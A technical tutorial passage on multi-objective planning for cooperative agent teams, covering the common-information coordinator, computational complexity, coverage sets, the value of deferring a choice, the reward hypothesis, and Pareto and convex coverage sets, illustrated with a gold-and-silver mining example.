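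Suppose a fair coin flip sets a bit to 0 or 1, and only agent 1 sees it. Each agent then chooses 0 or 1. The team receives a reward of 1 on objective 1 if both actions equal the bit, and a reward of 1 on objective 2 if the actions differ. A hypothetical single agent that sees the bit and chooses both actions can match them to the bit and get (1, 0), or make them differ and get (0, 1).

In the real team, agent 2 doesn't know the bit, so its only deterministic policies are always to play 0 or always to play 1. Agent 1 has four: play 0, play 1, copy the bit, or play the opposite of the bit. If agent 2 always plays 0, the value vectors are:

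| Agent 1's policy | If the bit is 0 | If the bit is 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| Always play 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Copy the bit | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Play the opposite | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0.5) |

If agent 2 always plays 1, the same four averages appear in a different order. For two of them, (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), no other average is at least as good on both objectives and better on one. The team can't reach (1, 0), even by randomising, because agent 2's action will equal the bit only half the time however agent 2 chooses it.

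A planner who overlooked this would overestimate what the team can achieve. When objective 1 has weight 0.9, the all-seeing agent's best policy is worth 0.9, but the team's best is worth 0.5. The planner's coverage set would also include the instruction "play the bit", which agent 2 can't follow.

Private information can also create a trade-off that a planner who sees everything wouldn't face. In Garrido-Merchán's example, two rescuers look for a victim who is equally likely to be behind the left or the right door. Each rescuer gets a private signal that is correct 80% of the time, then enters a door. They score 10 if both enter the victim's door, −10 if both enter the empty one, and a penalty if they split up. A planner who saw both signals would keep them together and score 6 on average. If the penalty is 2, the rescuers do best by following their own signals, which scores 5.36 on average.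 If the penalty is 20, following their signals averages −0.4, so they do better to agree on a door in advance and ignore their signals, which averages 0.

The penalty for a split is fixed in that example, but we can instead treat the door score and avoiding splits as two objectives. Rescuers who follow their signals split up 32% of the time, so their value vector is (6, −0.32), while rescuers who always use the same door get (0, 0). Following the signals is better as long as the penalty is less than 18.75. If the penalty is unknown, a coverage set for the real team needs both policies. The all-seeing planner can achieve (6, 0), so it needs only one policy.

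### A coordinator who knows only what everyone knows

Nayyar and colleagues repair the reduction by giving the imagined agent, a coordinator, less information and a different kind of action. Their construction has four steps.

The first step is to divide what each member knows into common information, which every member has, and private information, which is everything else. In a fleet of vans, a price broadcast on the radio is common information, and a flooded road that only one driver has seen is private.

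A coordinator that sees only the common information doesn't know about the flood, so it can't tell a driver how to respond.

The coordinator therefore gives each member a rule instead of an action. Nayyar and colleagues call this rule a prescription, and it assigns an action to everything the member might privately know. A prescription might be "if the road is flooded, go to the second mine, and otherwise go to the first". Each member then takes the action its prescription assigns to what it privately knows.

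The problem with the bit has no common information. The coordinator can give agent 1 any of four prescriptions and agent 2 either of two. The eight possible pairs are exactly the joint policies of the real team, and (1, 0) is no longer among the results. If both agents could see the bit, it would be common information, and the coordinator could observe it before telling both agents to play it. No information would then be private, so each prescription would just be an action, as in ordinary flattening.

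To see why the repair is exact, write c for the common information and pᵢ for member i's private information. A joint policy of the team has one rule gᵢ(c, pᵢ) for each member. The matching policy d of the coordinator reads c and hands out what remains of each rule:

d(c) = (g₁(c, ·), …, gₙ(c, ·))

The dot marks where the member fills in its private information. In the other direction, if the coordinator's policy gives member i the prescription dᵢ(c), the member's own rule is to apply that prescription to pᵢ. Matching policies choose the same actions in every situation, so they have the same expected cost. For problems with many steps, Nayyar and colleagues assume that the members share information by a fixed protocol and that common information never gets lost. The members can then always work out which prescriptions the coordinator issued earlier.

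This covers teams whose members share everything they see, either after a fixed delay or at regular intervals, as well as teams whose members share only their actions or nothing at all. The original proof applies to finite sets of states, observations and actions. For one-shot team problems, *Common Information Approach for Static Team Problems with Polish Spaces* (Saldi, 2023) extends the approach to continuous quantities, such as the angle of a turbine.

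The coordinator doesn't have to exist. *Common Information based Approximate State Representations in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kao and Subramanian, 2021) points out that its computation uses only common information, so every member can carry it out. If the computation involves random sampling, members could get different results. *Online Planning for Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Zhang, Miehling and Başar, 2019) prevents this by giving all agents the same random number generator.

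### What the coordinator needs to remember

A single agent that sees only part of the state can plan with a belief, a probability for each state given what it has observed. A team member needs more than this, because what happens next also depends on its teammates' actions. Those actions depend on what the teammates have seen and on what they believe the member has seen, and so on without end.

The coordinator avoids this regress because it knows every rule it has issued. Nayyar and colleagues prove that it can choose rules optimally using only a probability for each combination of the state and all the members' private information. Its problem is therefore a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of a single decision-maker who sees part of the state.

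If the members never communicate or observe anything in common, the coordinator learns nothing during the run, and its distribution is then called an occupancy state. For the two rescuers, the occupancy state has eight entries once the signals have arrived. The four entries with the victim on the left have probability 0.32 for both signals being correct, 0.08 for only the first being correct, 0.08 for only the second, and 0.02 for both being wrong. The four entries with the victim on the right have the same probabilities.

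*Solving Hierarchical Information-Sharing Dec-POMDPs* (Peralez, Delage and colleagues, 2024) describes this kind of coordinator as a planner that works offline. It sees neither the state nor what the members have observed, but it remembers the rules it has prescribed. Without any shared observations, the current occupancy state and the next set of rules determine the next occupancy state, so the planner can choose every rule before the run begins.

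### From one cost to a vector of rewards

Nayyar and colleagues prove their result for a single cost, which is a reward with a minus sign. The extension to several objectives used here is an inference from their proof. The translation between the team's policy g and the coordinator's policy d doesn't refer to the cost function, so the same pair of policies matches whatever the cost is. Applying the result to each objective k in turn gives

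V₁(g) = V₁(d), V₂(g) = V₂(d), …, V_d(g) = V_d(d)

where the subscript d stands for the number of objectives. The team and the coordinator therefore have the same value vectors, and a coverage set for one translates into a coverage set for the other. Since matching policies take the same actions in every situation, the distribution of returns is also the same, and the inference holds under ESR as well.

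Some of the coordinator's shortcuts need more care with vectors. In an example from Nayyar and colleagues, two controllers share one signal, and each also has a private signal. Every signal and action has two possible values, so each controller has 16 possible strategies, and a direct search compares 16 × 16 = 256 pairs. The coordinator can instead treat each value of the shared signal separately, comparing 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of prescriptions for each value, or 32 in total.

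This works because the expected cost is a sum of two parts, one for each value of the shared signal, and the coordinator can minimise each part separately. The same is true of any linear utility, but not in general of a non-linear utility under SER. If the jeweller's team sees a shared coin flip and judges heads and tails separately, it will reject DDD, which alone is worth less than BBB. Yet playing DDD on heads and BBB on tails is worth more than always playing BBB. The coordinator still represents the team exactly, but it must keep several candidates for each value of the signal and compare their combinations.

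### What the reduction costs

Flattening makes a team's problem simpler to describe, but not smaller. If each of n members has k actions, the imagined agent has kⁿ joint actions. Thirty members with two actions each have more than a billion. Rădulescu and colleagues add that a larger space of policies leads to much larger coverage sets when the utility function is unknown. Algorithms for large teams avoid listing every joint action by using the fact that each member directly affects only a few others.

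Private information makes the numbers grow faster still, because the coordinator chooses among rules. A member with k actions and m possible pieces of private information has kᵐ possible prescriptions. Garrido-Merchán works out some cases for a single step:

| Members | Private observations each | Actions each | Prescriptions per member | Combinations for the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
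| 2 | 4 | 3 | 81 | 6,561 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 65,536 | about 280 trillion |

Private information accumulates over many steps. Suppose each of two members has two actions and receives one of two private observations between steps. Over three steps, a member can have 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 different observation histories. A policy assigns an action to each history, so each member has 2⁷ = 128 policies and the pair has 16,384 joint policies. With four steps, each member has 15 possible histories, and the pair has more than a billion joint policies. The number of histories grows exponentially with the number of steps, and the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of histories.

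Better algorithms can't remove this difficulty in general. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) proves that planning over a finite number of steps is NEXP-complete for two or more agents who see different parts of the state. NEXP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time, and they provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. The result also holds for three or more agents whose combined observations always reveal the state.

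With a single objective and a finite number of steps, the cases compare as follows:

| Who decides | What they see | Difficulty of finding the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | The full state | Polynomial time |
| A team | The full state | Polynomial in the number of states and joint actions |
| One agent | Part of the state | PSPACE-complete |
| A team | Different parts of the state | NEXP-complete |

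PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Computer scientists widely believe it is smaller than NEXP. The coordinator turns the last kind of problem into the kind above it, a POMDP, but the POMDP can be exponentially larger than the original. Garrido-Merchán notes that no efficient translation into a POMDP of moderate size can exist unless PSPACE and NEXP are the same.

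Adding objectives can't make the worst case easier. Any problem with one objective becomes a problem with two if we add a second objective whose reward is always 0. A coverage set for the new problem must contain an optimal policy for the old one, so computing the set is at least as hard as finding that policy.

These results concern the worst case, and many real teams have structure that can make the problem easier. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) identify classes of team problems that range in difficulty from NEXP down to polynomial time. The classes depend on features such as whether members' actions affect one another's states or observations, and whether the team has to reach a goal. They also find that letting members communicate doesn't change the worst-case difficulty of any class they consider, although it can improve the team's performance.

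Peralez and colleagues study teams with a chain of command, in which each member sees everything that the member below it has seen and done. A line of self-driving vehicles has this form if each vehicle passes all its data to the one behind. A planner for a general team must choose all the members' rules for a step together, but with a chain of command it can choose them one member at a time, starting at the bottom. This takes exponentially less time, and the resulting joint policy is still optimal.

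## Why compute a set instead of one best joint policy

Treating a team as one decision-maker does not settle whether it should compute one plan or several. For example, a mining company that must plan before it knows the prices can guess them and commit to the best plan for that guess, or it can prepare several plans and choose one when the prices are known. Preparing several plans takes more computation, so the company needs a reason to do it.

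### Working backwards from the outcome

Rădulescu and colleagues determine the right output by starting from the final phase, execution. In this phase, the team carries out only one joint policy π, however many the planner prepared, and the user gets utility u(V(π)).

In the selection phase, which comes just before that, somebody picks one of the available policies. The user can get the highest possible utility only if one of them maximises u(V(π)).

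During planning, u is unknown except that it belongs to some class 𝒰, such as all linear utility functions. To guarantee a good choice later, the planner must supply at least one best policy for every u in 𝒰.

The survey by Roijers and colleagues defines such a set formally for one agent, and flattening carries the definition over to teams. Let Π be the joint policies that the team may use. The undominated set contains every policy that is best for some possible utility function:

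U(Π) = {π ∈ Π : for some u ∈ 𝒰, u(V(π)) ≥ u(V(π′)) for all π′ ∈ Π}

A set C is a coverage set if it meets two conditions:

- C is a subset of U(Π).
- For every u ∈ 𝒰, there is a π ∈ C such that u(V(π)) ≥ u(V(π′)) for all π′ ∈ Π.

Under ESR, E[u(G) | π] takes the place of u(V(π)).

In the gold and silver problem, {DDD, BBB} is a coverage set for all linear utility functions. Adding DDB would violate the first condition, because DDB isn't the best joint action for any weights. Removing BBB would violate the second, because the set would no longer contain a best policy for an owner who cares mostly about silver.

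A coverage set can be much smaller than the undominated set. When gold has a weight of 5/8, DDD and BBB are equally good, and so is any random mixture of the two. If the team has shared randomness, the undominated set is therefore infinite, but DDD and BBB still cover every weight.

The size of the set also depends on what the planner knows about u. If the owner is sure that gold's weight will be at least 0.7, DDD alone is a coverage set. A single best joint policy is therefore a special case of a coverage set, which occurs when one policy is best for every utility function that is still possible.

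Roijers and colleagues also warn that in problems with many steps and several objectives, whether a policy belongs in the coverage set can depend on where runs are likely to start. The planner therefore needs to describe the starting conditions accurately. With one objective and a fully visible state, by contrast, the same policy can be best from every starting state.

### When the utility function becomes clear

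Roijers and colleagues describe three situations that call for multi-objective methods, which differ in when the utility function becomes available.

In the first, which they call the unknown weights scenario, the user learns the utility function after planning but before acting. Their example is a public transport system that tries to reduce both travel times and pollution. Economists can put a price on the working time that commuters lose, and the operator must buy pollution credits on an open market. Both objectives therefore convert into money, but the price of credits changes constantly, and the system may be too complex to replan every day. The operator can compute a coverage set once, when it has plenty of computing power, and then use each day's price to pick the best policy:

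π* = argmax over π ∈ C of u(V(π))

Information other than prices may also be missing. Hayes and colleagues point out that wind farm operators don't fully understand how storms and the wakes of other turbines affect how long components last. An operator may therefore be unable to say in advance how much extra power justifies a given amount of stress on the turbines.

In the decision support scenario, nobody writes the utility function down. Suppose a new train line would make the transport system more efficient but spoil a beautiful view. Planners could estimate the value of the view from the fall in nearby house prices, but Roijers and colleagues argue that people find it much harder to weigh hypothetical trade-offs than to choose between real alternatives. An algorithm therefore computes the coverage set, and a person picks a policy from it. That choice reflects a utility function even if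 the person couldn't state it.

These two situations look different to the user, but the algorithm has to return a coverage set in both. In the known weights scenario, the utility function is available before planning, so the algorithm returns one policy.

Hayes and colleagues add three more situations, the last two of which call for a set. In the first, an agent asks the user questions while it is still learning, so it can work towards a single policy. In the second, the user's priorities keep changing, as when a new government inherits a military purchasing programme. In the third, the user chooses a policy, reviews the results and then adjusts the choice.

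A review can also reveal a problem that choosing another policy from the set can't fix. In an example from Hayes and colleagues, a traffic controller treats pollution across a city as one objective, and a map then shows high pollution around a school. The designers need to make pollution near sensitive places a separate objective and compute a new set. A coverage set protects the user only against uncertainty about how much the listed objectives matter, not against a missing objective.

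### What it costs to commit early

Let w be the weight on gold, so that silver has weight 1 − w. The two plans in the mining company's coverage set then have these utilities:

DDD: 7w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 5w

BBB: 4w + 7(1 − w) = 7 − 3w

BBB and DDD have equal value when 2 + 5w = 7 − 3w, which gives w = 5/8. BBB is better below that point and DDD above it.

| Weight on gold | DDD | BBB | Loss from committing to DDD | Loss from committing to BBB |
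|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 3.25 | 6.25 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.625 | 5.125 | 5.125 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 5.75 | 4.75 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 4.3 | 0 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 3 |

If w turns out to be 0.9, the best joint policy is DDD. A team that has committed to BBB and can no longer switch gets 2.2 less than it would with DDD, a loss of about a third.

Adjusting weights by trial and error is also a poor way to explore the options. Hayes and colleagues describe engineers who choose weights, look at the resulting behaviour, and repeat until it is acceptable. In the table, raising w from 0.5 to 0.6 changes nothing, but raising it further to 0.65 increases gold from 4 to 7 and cuts silver from 7 to 2. An engineer who stopped at 0.6 would not learn that DDD was available.

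Hayes and colleagues report an engineering example. One study trained a controller to engage a wet clutch quickly and smoothly, using a single reward that combined the two aims. The results were acceptable, but a later study found some better policies by trying several utility functions with different settings.

### The case for a single policy

The losses in the table don't yet justify computing a set. A planner who is unsure about w can assign probabilities to its possible values and maximise expected utility, as decision theory recommends. With linear utility, this gives a single policy.

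Suppose a policy yields g units of gold and s units of silver, and let w̄ be the average value of w under the planner's probabilities. The policy's expected utility is

E[wg + (1 − w)s] = w̄g + (1 − w̄)s

The result depends on w only through its average, w̄, so a planner who maximises utility at w̄ does as well as anyone can without further information, however uncertain w is. If every value of w between 0 and 1 is equally likely, then w̄ = 0.5 and the best policy is BBB, with an expected utility of 5.5. Keeping DDD in reserve doesn't help if the team must act before it learns more about w, because the team would never have a reason to use it.

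Hayes and colleagues describe a mathematical equivalence that leads to the same conclusion. If only one objective matters, and each weight is the probability that its objective is the one that matters, then linear utility is the expected value of a policy for someone who holds this belief and never receives evidence about it. A coverage set contains the best policy for every possible belief, but a decision-maker whose belief never changes needs only one of them.

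The argument also applies to non-linear utility. If the planner has probabilities for several utility functions, it can average them into one function, ū(v) = E[u(v)], and look for a policy that maximises ū. This may be hard, but the solution is still a single policy.

If no information arrives, the team still has to choose a single policy, even if the planner has no trustworthy probabilities. Lacking them makes the choice harder, and a set with two policies doesn't settle which to use.

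When the overall level of prices varies, the planner must also average the prices themselves rather than weights that sum to one. Such weights are enough to rank policies at known prices, but averaging them can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose gold and silver will sell at either 60 and 20 or 5 and 15, with equal probability. The gold weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and their average of 0.5 favours BBB. But the average prices are 32.5 and 17.5, which give gold a weight of 0.65 and favour DDD. DDD is the right choice because its average revenue is 262.5, compared with 252.5 for BBB. The calculations with w below assume that the two prices always add up to the same total.

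### The value of waiting

The case for a single policy fails when the team learns something between planning and acting. Suppose again that all values of w are equally likely, but that the company learns w before the vans leave. With probability 5/8 it keeps to BBB. With probability 3/8, w is above 5/8 and the company switches to DDD, which gains it

(2 + 5w) − (7 − 3w) = 8w − 5

This gain rises steadily from 0 at w = 5/8 to 3 at w = 1, so it averages 1.5 when the company switches. The expected utility of choosing from the set is therefore

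5.5 + (3/8 × 1.5) = 6.0625

Being able to wait is worth 0.5625 units of utility a day. If preparing the set reduces utility by 10 more units than preparing BBB alone, and the company faces the same problem every day, the total gain from waiting exceeds that extra loss on the eighteenth day.

Apart from the effort of computing the set, choosing a policy after learning w is never worse on average than choosing one before. The two are equally good if one policy is best at every weight that might occur. For example, if w always lies between 0 and 0.6, BBB is the best choice throughout, and there is no need to compute the second plan.

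Partial information about w can give most of the benefit of knowing it exactly. Suppose the company learns only whether w is above or below 0.5. If it is below, the average weight is 0.25 and BBB is worth 6.25. If it is above, the average is 0.75 and DDD is worth 5.75. Expected utility across the two cases is 6.

A company that can replan quickly does not need the set, because it can wait for the prices and compute one optimum. With three agents and eight joint actions, anybody could do that in a minute. With thirty agents and more than a billion joint actions, the prices may have changed by the time the computation ends. Roijers and colleagues make this point in the paper that introduced the mining example, noting that the expected change in prices grows with time. In an extreme case, each day's weight is independent of the previous day's, and the company always uses the plan that was best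 for yesterday's weight. It averages 5.125, less than it would get by always playing BBB.

Switching plans can also be expensive. In the military example, Hayes and colleagues note that changing course means winding down some production lines, starting others and retraining personnel. Suppose the mining company has already prepared its vans for BBB, and changing to DDD reduces utility by 1. Switching is then worthwhile only when w is above 0.75, and the value of waiting falls from 0.5625 to 0.25. The definition of a coverage set doesn't include these losses, so a user who expects to switch often should add them to the calculation.

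### When the utility function is known from the start

If utility is linear and the planner knows the weights, it can apply them to each reward vector as it arrives. This turns the problem into an ordinary one with a single reward, which standard methods can solve. It works because linear utility gives the same result whether it is applied before or after the rewards are summed and averaged. Even then, Roijers and colleagues note, in large problems it may be easier to estimate the value of each objective separately and combine the estimates afterwards.

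A known non-linear utility function is harder to apply early. Suppose the jeweller, who needs equal amounts of gold and silver, receives (3, 0) on Monday and (0, 3) on Tuesday and makes the alloy on Wednesday. The total is (3, 3), which is worth 3. But if the planner converts each day's reward into utility as it arrives, each day is worth 0, and the utilities add up to 0.

Roijers and colleagues give a similar example with the Tchebycheff function, which scores a vector by how far it falls short of an ideal point. Most of the penalty comes from the worst shortfall. If the ideal is (3, 3) and the two objectives have equal weight, the vectors (0, 3) and (3, 0) add up to (3, 3), which gets the top score of 0. Scored separately, they get −1.515 each, or −3.03 in total.

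The planner can fix this by adding what the team has received so far to the state. A jeweller with spare gold should then look for silver, and one with spare silver should look for gold. But the number of states grows quickly. Over 100 days with up to 7 units of each metal a day, each original state could have as many as 701 × 701 = 491,401 different pairs of running totals.

If utility depends on long-run averages, as it does under SER, the best policy may also need to randomise. A jeweller with a storeroom does best when the team plays DDD on 3/8 of days and BBB on the rest, which yields an average of 5.125 of each metal. No single joint action is worth more than 4 to the jeweller, so a method restricted to deterministic policies would miss the best policy.

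Such difficulties are a reason to use methods designed for several objectives, but not to compute a coverage set. The jeweller knows the utility function and needs only one joint policy, however hard it is to find.

### Helping people choose

When a person makes the selection, the set saves them from having to specify w. Instead of giving an exact exchange rate between gold and silver, the mine's owner can choose between DDD and BBB just by deciding whether 3 extra units of gold are worth more than 5 extra units of silver.

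Hayes and colleagues argue that computing a set also leaves the decision to the right people. If an engineer fixes the weights for a reservoir in advance, the engineer is choosing for the government that owns it, and has to guess how the weights will affect its operation. With a set, the government can see the available trade-offs and choose for itself.

Keeping a separate value for each objective also makes a decision easier to discuss afterwards. In one example, a household robot knocks over a vase. With one combined reward, the robot could explain only that swerving would have lowered its value by 3.451. Separate objectives would let it explain that swerving would have spared the vase but raised the probability of bumping into the dog by 0.5%. The owner can then work out whether the robot misjudged the risk or gave it too much weight.

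People struggle to compare thousands of plans, though they can easily compare two. Rădulescu and colleagues note that their account of selection assumes a small number of separate alternatives. If there are too many alternatives, or they form a continuous range, users need an algorithm to help them choose, and they usually have no guarantee of ending up with the best policy.

Preference elicitation, which means learning a user's utility function by asking questions, can help the user choose a policy. With two objectives and linear utility, the planner can order the policies from most gold to least, ask the user to compare two neighbours in the middle, and discard the half that the answer rules out. Ten such questions are enough to find the best of 1,000 policies if the user answers consistently.

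Real users make mistakes, and their utility may not be linear. Zintgraf and colleagues address this in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2018). According to Hayes and colleagues, users say which of several outcomes they prefer, and the method fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the utility of each value vector and the uncertainty of that estimate. The method also assumes that more of any objective is never worse, which removes the need for questions with obvious answers.

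*Adaptive Alignment* (2024) describes another approach, in which the system starts from the current policy and moves to the nearest policy in the desired direction when the user's preferences shift. The policies stay fixed, so the system can respond without further learning. An owner could ask for a little more silver and see how much gold they would lose, without stating a weight.

Policies with similar values can still behave very differently. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (2026) demonstrates this with an environment in which some policies always move left and others with similar values always move right. The paper also develops a method that flags pairs of policies whose behaviour differs much more than their values would suggest, so that a person can inspect them. The environment was designed to produce this effect, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. But it does show that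 coverage sets assume the user cares only about the value vector. If two van plans yield the same metals but one sends heavy traffic past a school, an owner who minds the traffic needs to add it as an objective.

Choosing also takes time that the team may not have. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes a parrot loose in an automated factory. If the system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production, it can ask a responsible person or shut down safely if there is time. If the parrot flies straight into the production line, the system has to act at once, and people can only review its decision later.

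### Whether one reward can express any goal

Some researchers doubt that vector rewards are necessary. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward. In the 2021 paper *Reward is Enough*, David Silver, Sutton and two colleagues argued that maximising such a reward could account for intelligence in general. They acknowledged that agents can have several objectives, but held that a scalar reward can represent a weighted combination of them.

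Vamplew and colleagues replied that a weighted sum rules out some trade-offs a user might want, and that a single number can't represent some kinds of utility. They also argued that an agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt almost immediately when its user's priorities change, but an agent that has seen only the combined reward has no basis for doing so. This second argument supports computing a set, while the first concerns only what a reward can express.

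*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) shows exactly when the hypothesis holds. A goal must satisfy the four standard axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory, plus a fifth about how preferences carry over from one time step to the next. One of the four, independence, requires that if a user prefers A to B, they must also prefer a gamble between A and C to a gamble with the same odds between B and C.

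Goals with a minimum requirement can break this axiom. Suppose the owner wants as much gold as possible on average, provided that silver averages at least 4. The owner then prefers DDB, with (5, 4), to DDD, with (7, 2), which provides too little silver. If each plan is replaced with an even gamble between it and BBB, the gamble with DDB averages (4.5, 5.5) and the gamble with DDD averages (5.5, 4.5). Both meet the requirement, so the owner now prefers the gamble with DDD. Because the preference reverses, no single reward maximised in expectation can express this goal.

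Yet the owner still needs only one joint policy. Playing DDD on 60% of days and BBB on the rest yields (5.8, 4), and no joint policy that meets the requirement yields more gold. An owner who puts silver strictly first and uses gold only to break ties also needs only one policy, BBB. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, identify a condition under which preferences need a two-part reward with such a strict priority. A goal may therefore require a vector of rewards without requiring a set of policies.

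For the mining company, by contrast, the reward hypothesis holds, because revenue at any given prices is a single number that satisfies all the axioms. The company needs a set because it doesn't know the prices in time to tell which number to maximise.

The company could also keep a single reward by making the prices part of the state. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) observes that a state can include weights that depend on context, so having many objectives doesn't by itself refute the reward hypothesis. A single policy could then play DDD when w is above 5/8 and BBB otherwise, which is also worth 6.0625 on average. But to find this policy, the planner must work out what to do at every price, which is the same task as computing a coverage set. The vector form makes the task easier to organise because the totals (7, 2) and (4, 7) don't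 depend on the prices.

Silver and Sutton later suggested something similar, in a passage quoted in the forum post *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. They accept that pursuing a single reward seems a poor fit for an AI system that users can steer towards different goals. They propose a neural network that observes the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs a reward that matches the user's current goal. The reward is still one number at each moment, but it changes with the user's goal. The agent must either learn again after each change or already know how to act under many different rewards.

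The part of the debate most relevant to coverage sets is the axiom of completeness, which requires the user to be able to compare any two outcomes. Bowling and colleagues distinguish being indifferent between two options from having no preference at all. Someone who can't say how a faster train line compares with a lost view may have no preference at all, and then no utility function fully describes what they want. Roijers and colleagues assume that the final choice always reflects a utility function, even a hidden one. If the user has none, the coverage set still lists reasonable options, but there is no best one to find.

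## Which joint policies the set must contain

For the mining company, which sells its metals at market prices, DDD and BBB are enough for a coverage set. A different owner of the same mines might also need DDB. Which policies the set must contain depends on what the planner knows about the utility function, whether the team can randomise, and whether utility applies to the average over many runs (SER) or to each run separately (ESR).

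Two users with non-linear utility illustrate the differences. One is the jeweller, whose utility is the smaller of the two amounts. The other is a mint, whose utility is the amount of silver it receives if it also receives at least 5 units of gold, and zero otherwise.

### Pareto dominance and the Pareto coverage set

Suppose the planner knows only that the utility function never falls when an objective rises. The planner can then discard BDD, which yields (4, 3), because DDB yields more of both metals, (5, 4). In general, one joint policy Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one:

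V(π) ≻ V(π′) if Vᵢ(π) ≥ Vᵢ(π′) for every i, and Vᵢ(π) > Vᵢ(π′) for some i

The Pareto front contains every joint policy that no other joint policy dominates:

PF(Π) = {π ∈ Π : no π′ ∈ Π has V(π′) ≻ V(π)}

Five of the eight joint actions are dominated. DDB dominates BDD, BBB dominates BDB and BBD, and almost every other joint action dominates DBD and DBB. That leaves DDD with (7, 2), DDB with (5, 4) and BBB with (4, 7).

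A Pareto coverage set (PCS) is a subset of the front that contains, for every joint policy in Π, a policy that either dominates it or has the same value vector. If a ninth joint action also yielded (7, 2), the front would include both that action and DDD, but a PCS would need only one of them. The gold and silver problem has no such ties on the front, so its only PCS is {DDD, DDB, BBB}.

A PCS covers every utility function that never falls when an objective improves. The set always contains a joint policy that is at least as good on every objective as the user's best one, and so has at least as high a utility. DDB has to stay in the set because of users like the mint. If the team can't randomise, DDB is worth 4 to the mint, while DDD is worth 2 and BBB is worth nothing.

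Roijers and colleagues define the front using only strictly increasing utility functions. A constant utility function also never decreases, but every joint policy is optimal under it, even DBD. Including constant functions would put all eight joint actions in the undominated set. The PCS covers these functions anyway, because any policy it contains is optimal for them.

### The convex coverage set

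If the planner also knows that utility is linear, more policies can go. The undominated set for linear utility is the convex hull:

CH(Π) = {π ∈ Π : for some w, w · V(π) ≥ w · V(π′) for all π′ ∈ Π}

The convex hull here contains only the joint policies that are best for at least one weight vector w, whereas the convex hull of a set of points in geometry also includes everything between them. A convex coverage set (CCS) is a subset of the hull that contains at least one best policy for every w.

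The definition uses ≥ to allow for ties. If a ninth joint action also yielded (7, 2), neither it nor DDD would ever be strictly better than all the others. With >, the definition would exclude both, and an owner who cares mostly about gold would lose the best option.

If w is the weight on gold, DDB has utility 5w + 4(1 − w) = 4 + w. The table compares DDB with the other two policies on the Pareto front.

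| Weight on gold | DDD | DDB | BBB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.25 | 4.25 | 6.25 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.625 | 5.125 | 4.625 | 5.125 |
| 0.75 | 5.75 | 4.75 | 4.75 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 4.9 | 4.3 |

DDB comes closest to being best at 5/8, where it is still 0.5 behind. It is never the best choice for an owner with linear utility, so the CCS is {DDD, BBB}.

Neither DDD nor BBB dominates DDB, but an equal mixture of the two does, because it averages (5.5, 4.5). Any mixture that plays DDD between 1/3 and 3/5 of the time is at least as good as DDB on both metals. Comparing policies in pairs is enough to find a PCS but not a CCS, because it can take several policies together to rule one out. Roijers and colleagues solve a linear program to find the weights that give a candidate its largest lead over the others. If that lead is negative, as it is for DDB, they remove the candidate.

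*Thinking in Trade-Offs* (Röpke, 2026) gives a similar example with traffic lights. One setting delays each vehicle by 10 minutes and scores 9 for safety, a second delays it by 8 minutes and scores 7, and a third delays it by 9 minutes and scores 7.5. All three are on the Pareto front. The third is not in the CCS, because using each of the first two half the time gives the same average delay and a higher average safety score of 8.

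A PCS always covers linear utility with non-negative weights too, because such utility never falls when an objective rises. A CCS is preferable because it is often much smaller. Roijers and colleagues criticise the common assumption that a PCS is the right answer, and argue that utility is linear in many situations. But Röpke cites studies of travel, health, water management and farming in which people's preferences were non-linear. Farmers, for instance, balance profit against risk and debt. Both points can be right, because utility is linear when it is based on fixed market prices but usually not when it is based on personal tastes.

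### Using mixtures to cover non-linear utility

Under SER, a team that can randomise may need only a CCS even when utility is non-linear. Roijers and colleagues credit this result to *Constructing stochastic mixture policies for episodic multiobjective reinforcement learning tasks* (Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues, 2009). A mixture policy draws one of several deterministic policies at the start of each run and follows it until the run ends. According to Rădulescu and colleagues, the 2009 paper warns that switching between policies during a run would probably cause erratic behaviour.

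The value vector of a mixture is the weighted average of the value vectors of its parts. If the team plays DDD with probability p and BBB otherwise, it averages

p(7, 2) + (1 − p)(4, 7) = (4 + 3p, 7 − 5p)

Neither a mint that judges average deliveries nor the jeweller with a storeroom needs DDB. The mint wants p = 1/3, which yields (5, 5.33). This is just enough gold, and it gives the mint a utility of 5.33, compared with 4 from DDB. The jeweller wants p = 3/8, which yields 5.125 of each metal.

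For any joint policy, some mixture of CCS policies does at least as well on every objective. Suppose instead that a joint policy had a value vector v that no mixture could match. The vectors that mixtures can match form a convex region, so a straight line, or a flat surface if there are more than two objectives, would separate v from the region. Its direction gives a weight vector w, and no weight is negative because the region also includes everything worse than a mixture. At these weights, v would be worth more than every policy in the CCS, which is impossible because the CCS contains a best policy for every w.

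For any joint policy, some mixture of CCS policies is at least as good on every objective, so no user whose utility never falls when an objective improves can do better than with these mixtures. A coverage set for all such users would have to contain infinitely many mixtures, one for each point on the line from (4, 7) to (7, 2), but the planner can store DDD and BBB and work out p once the utility function is known.

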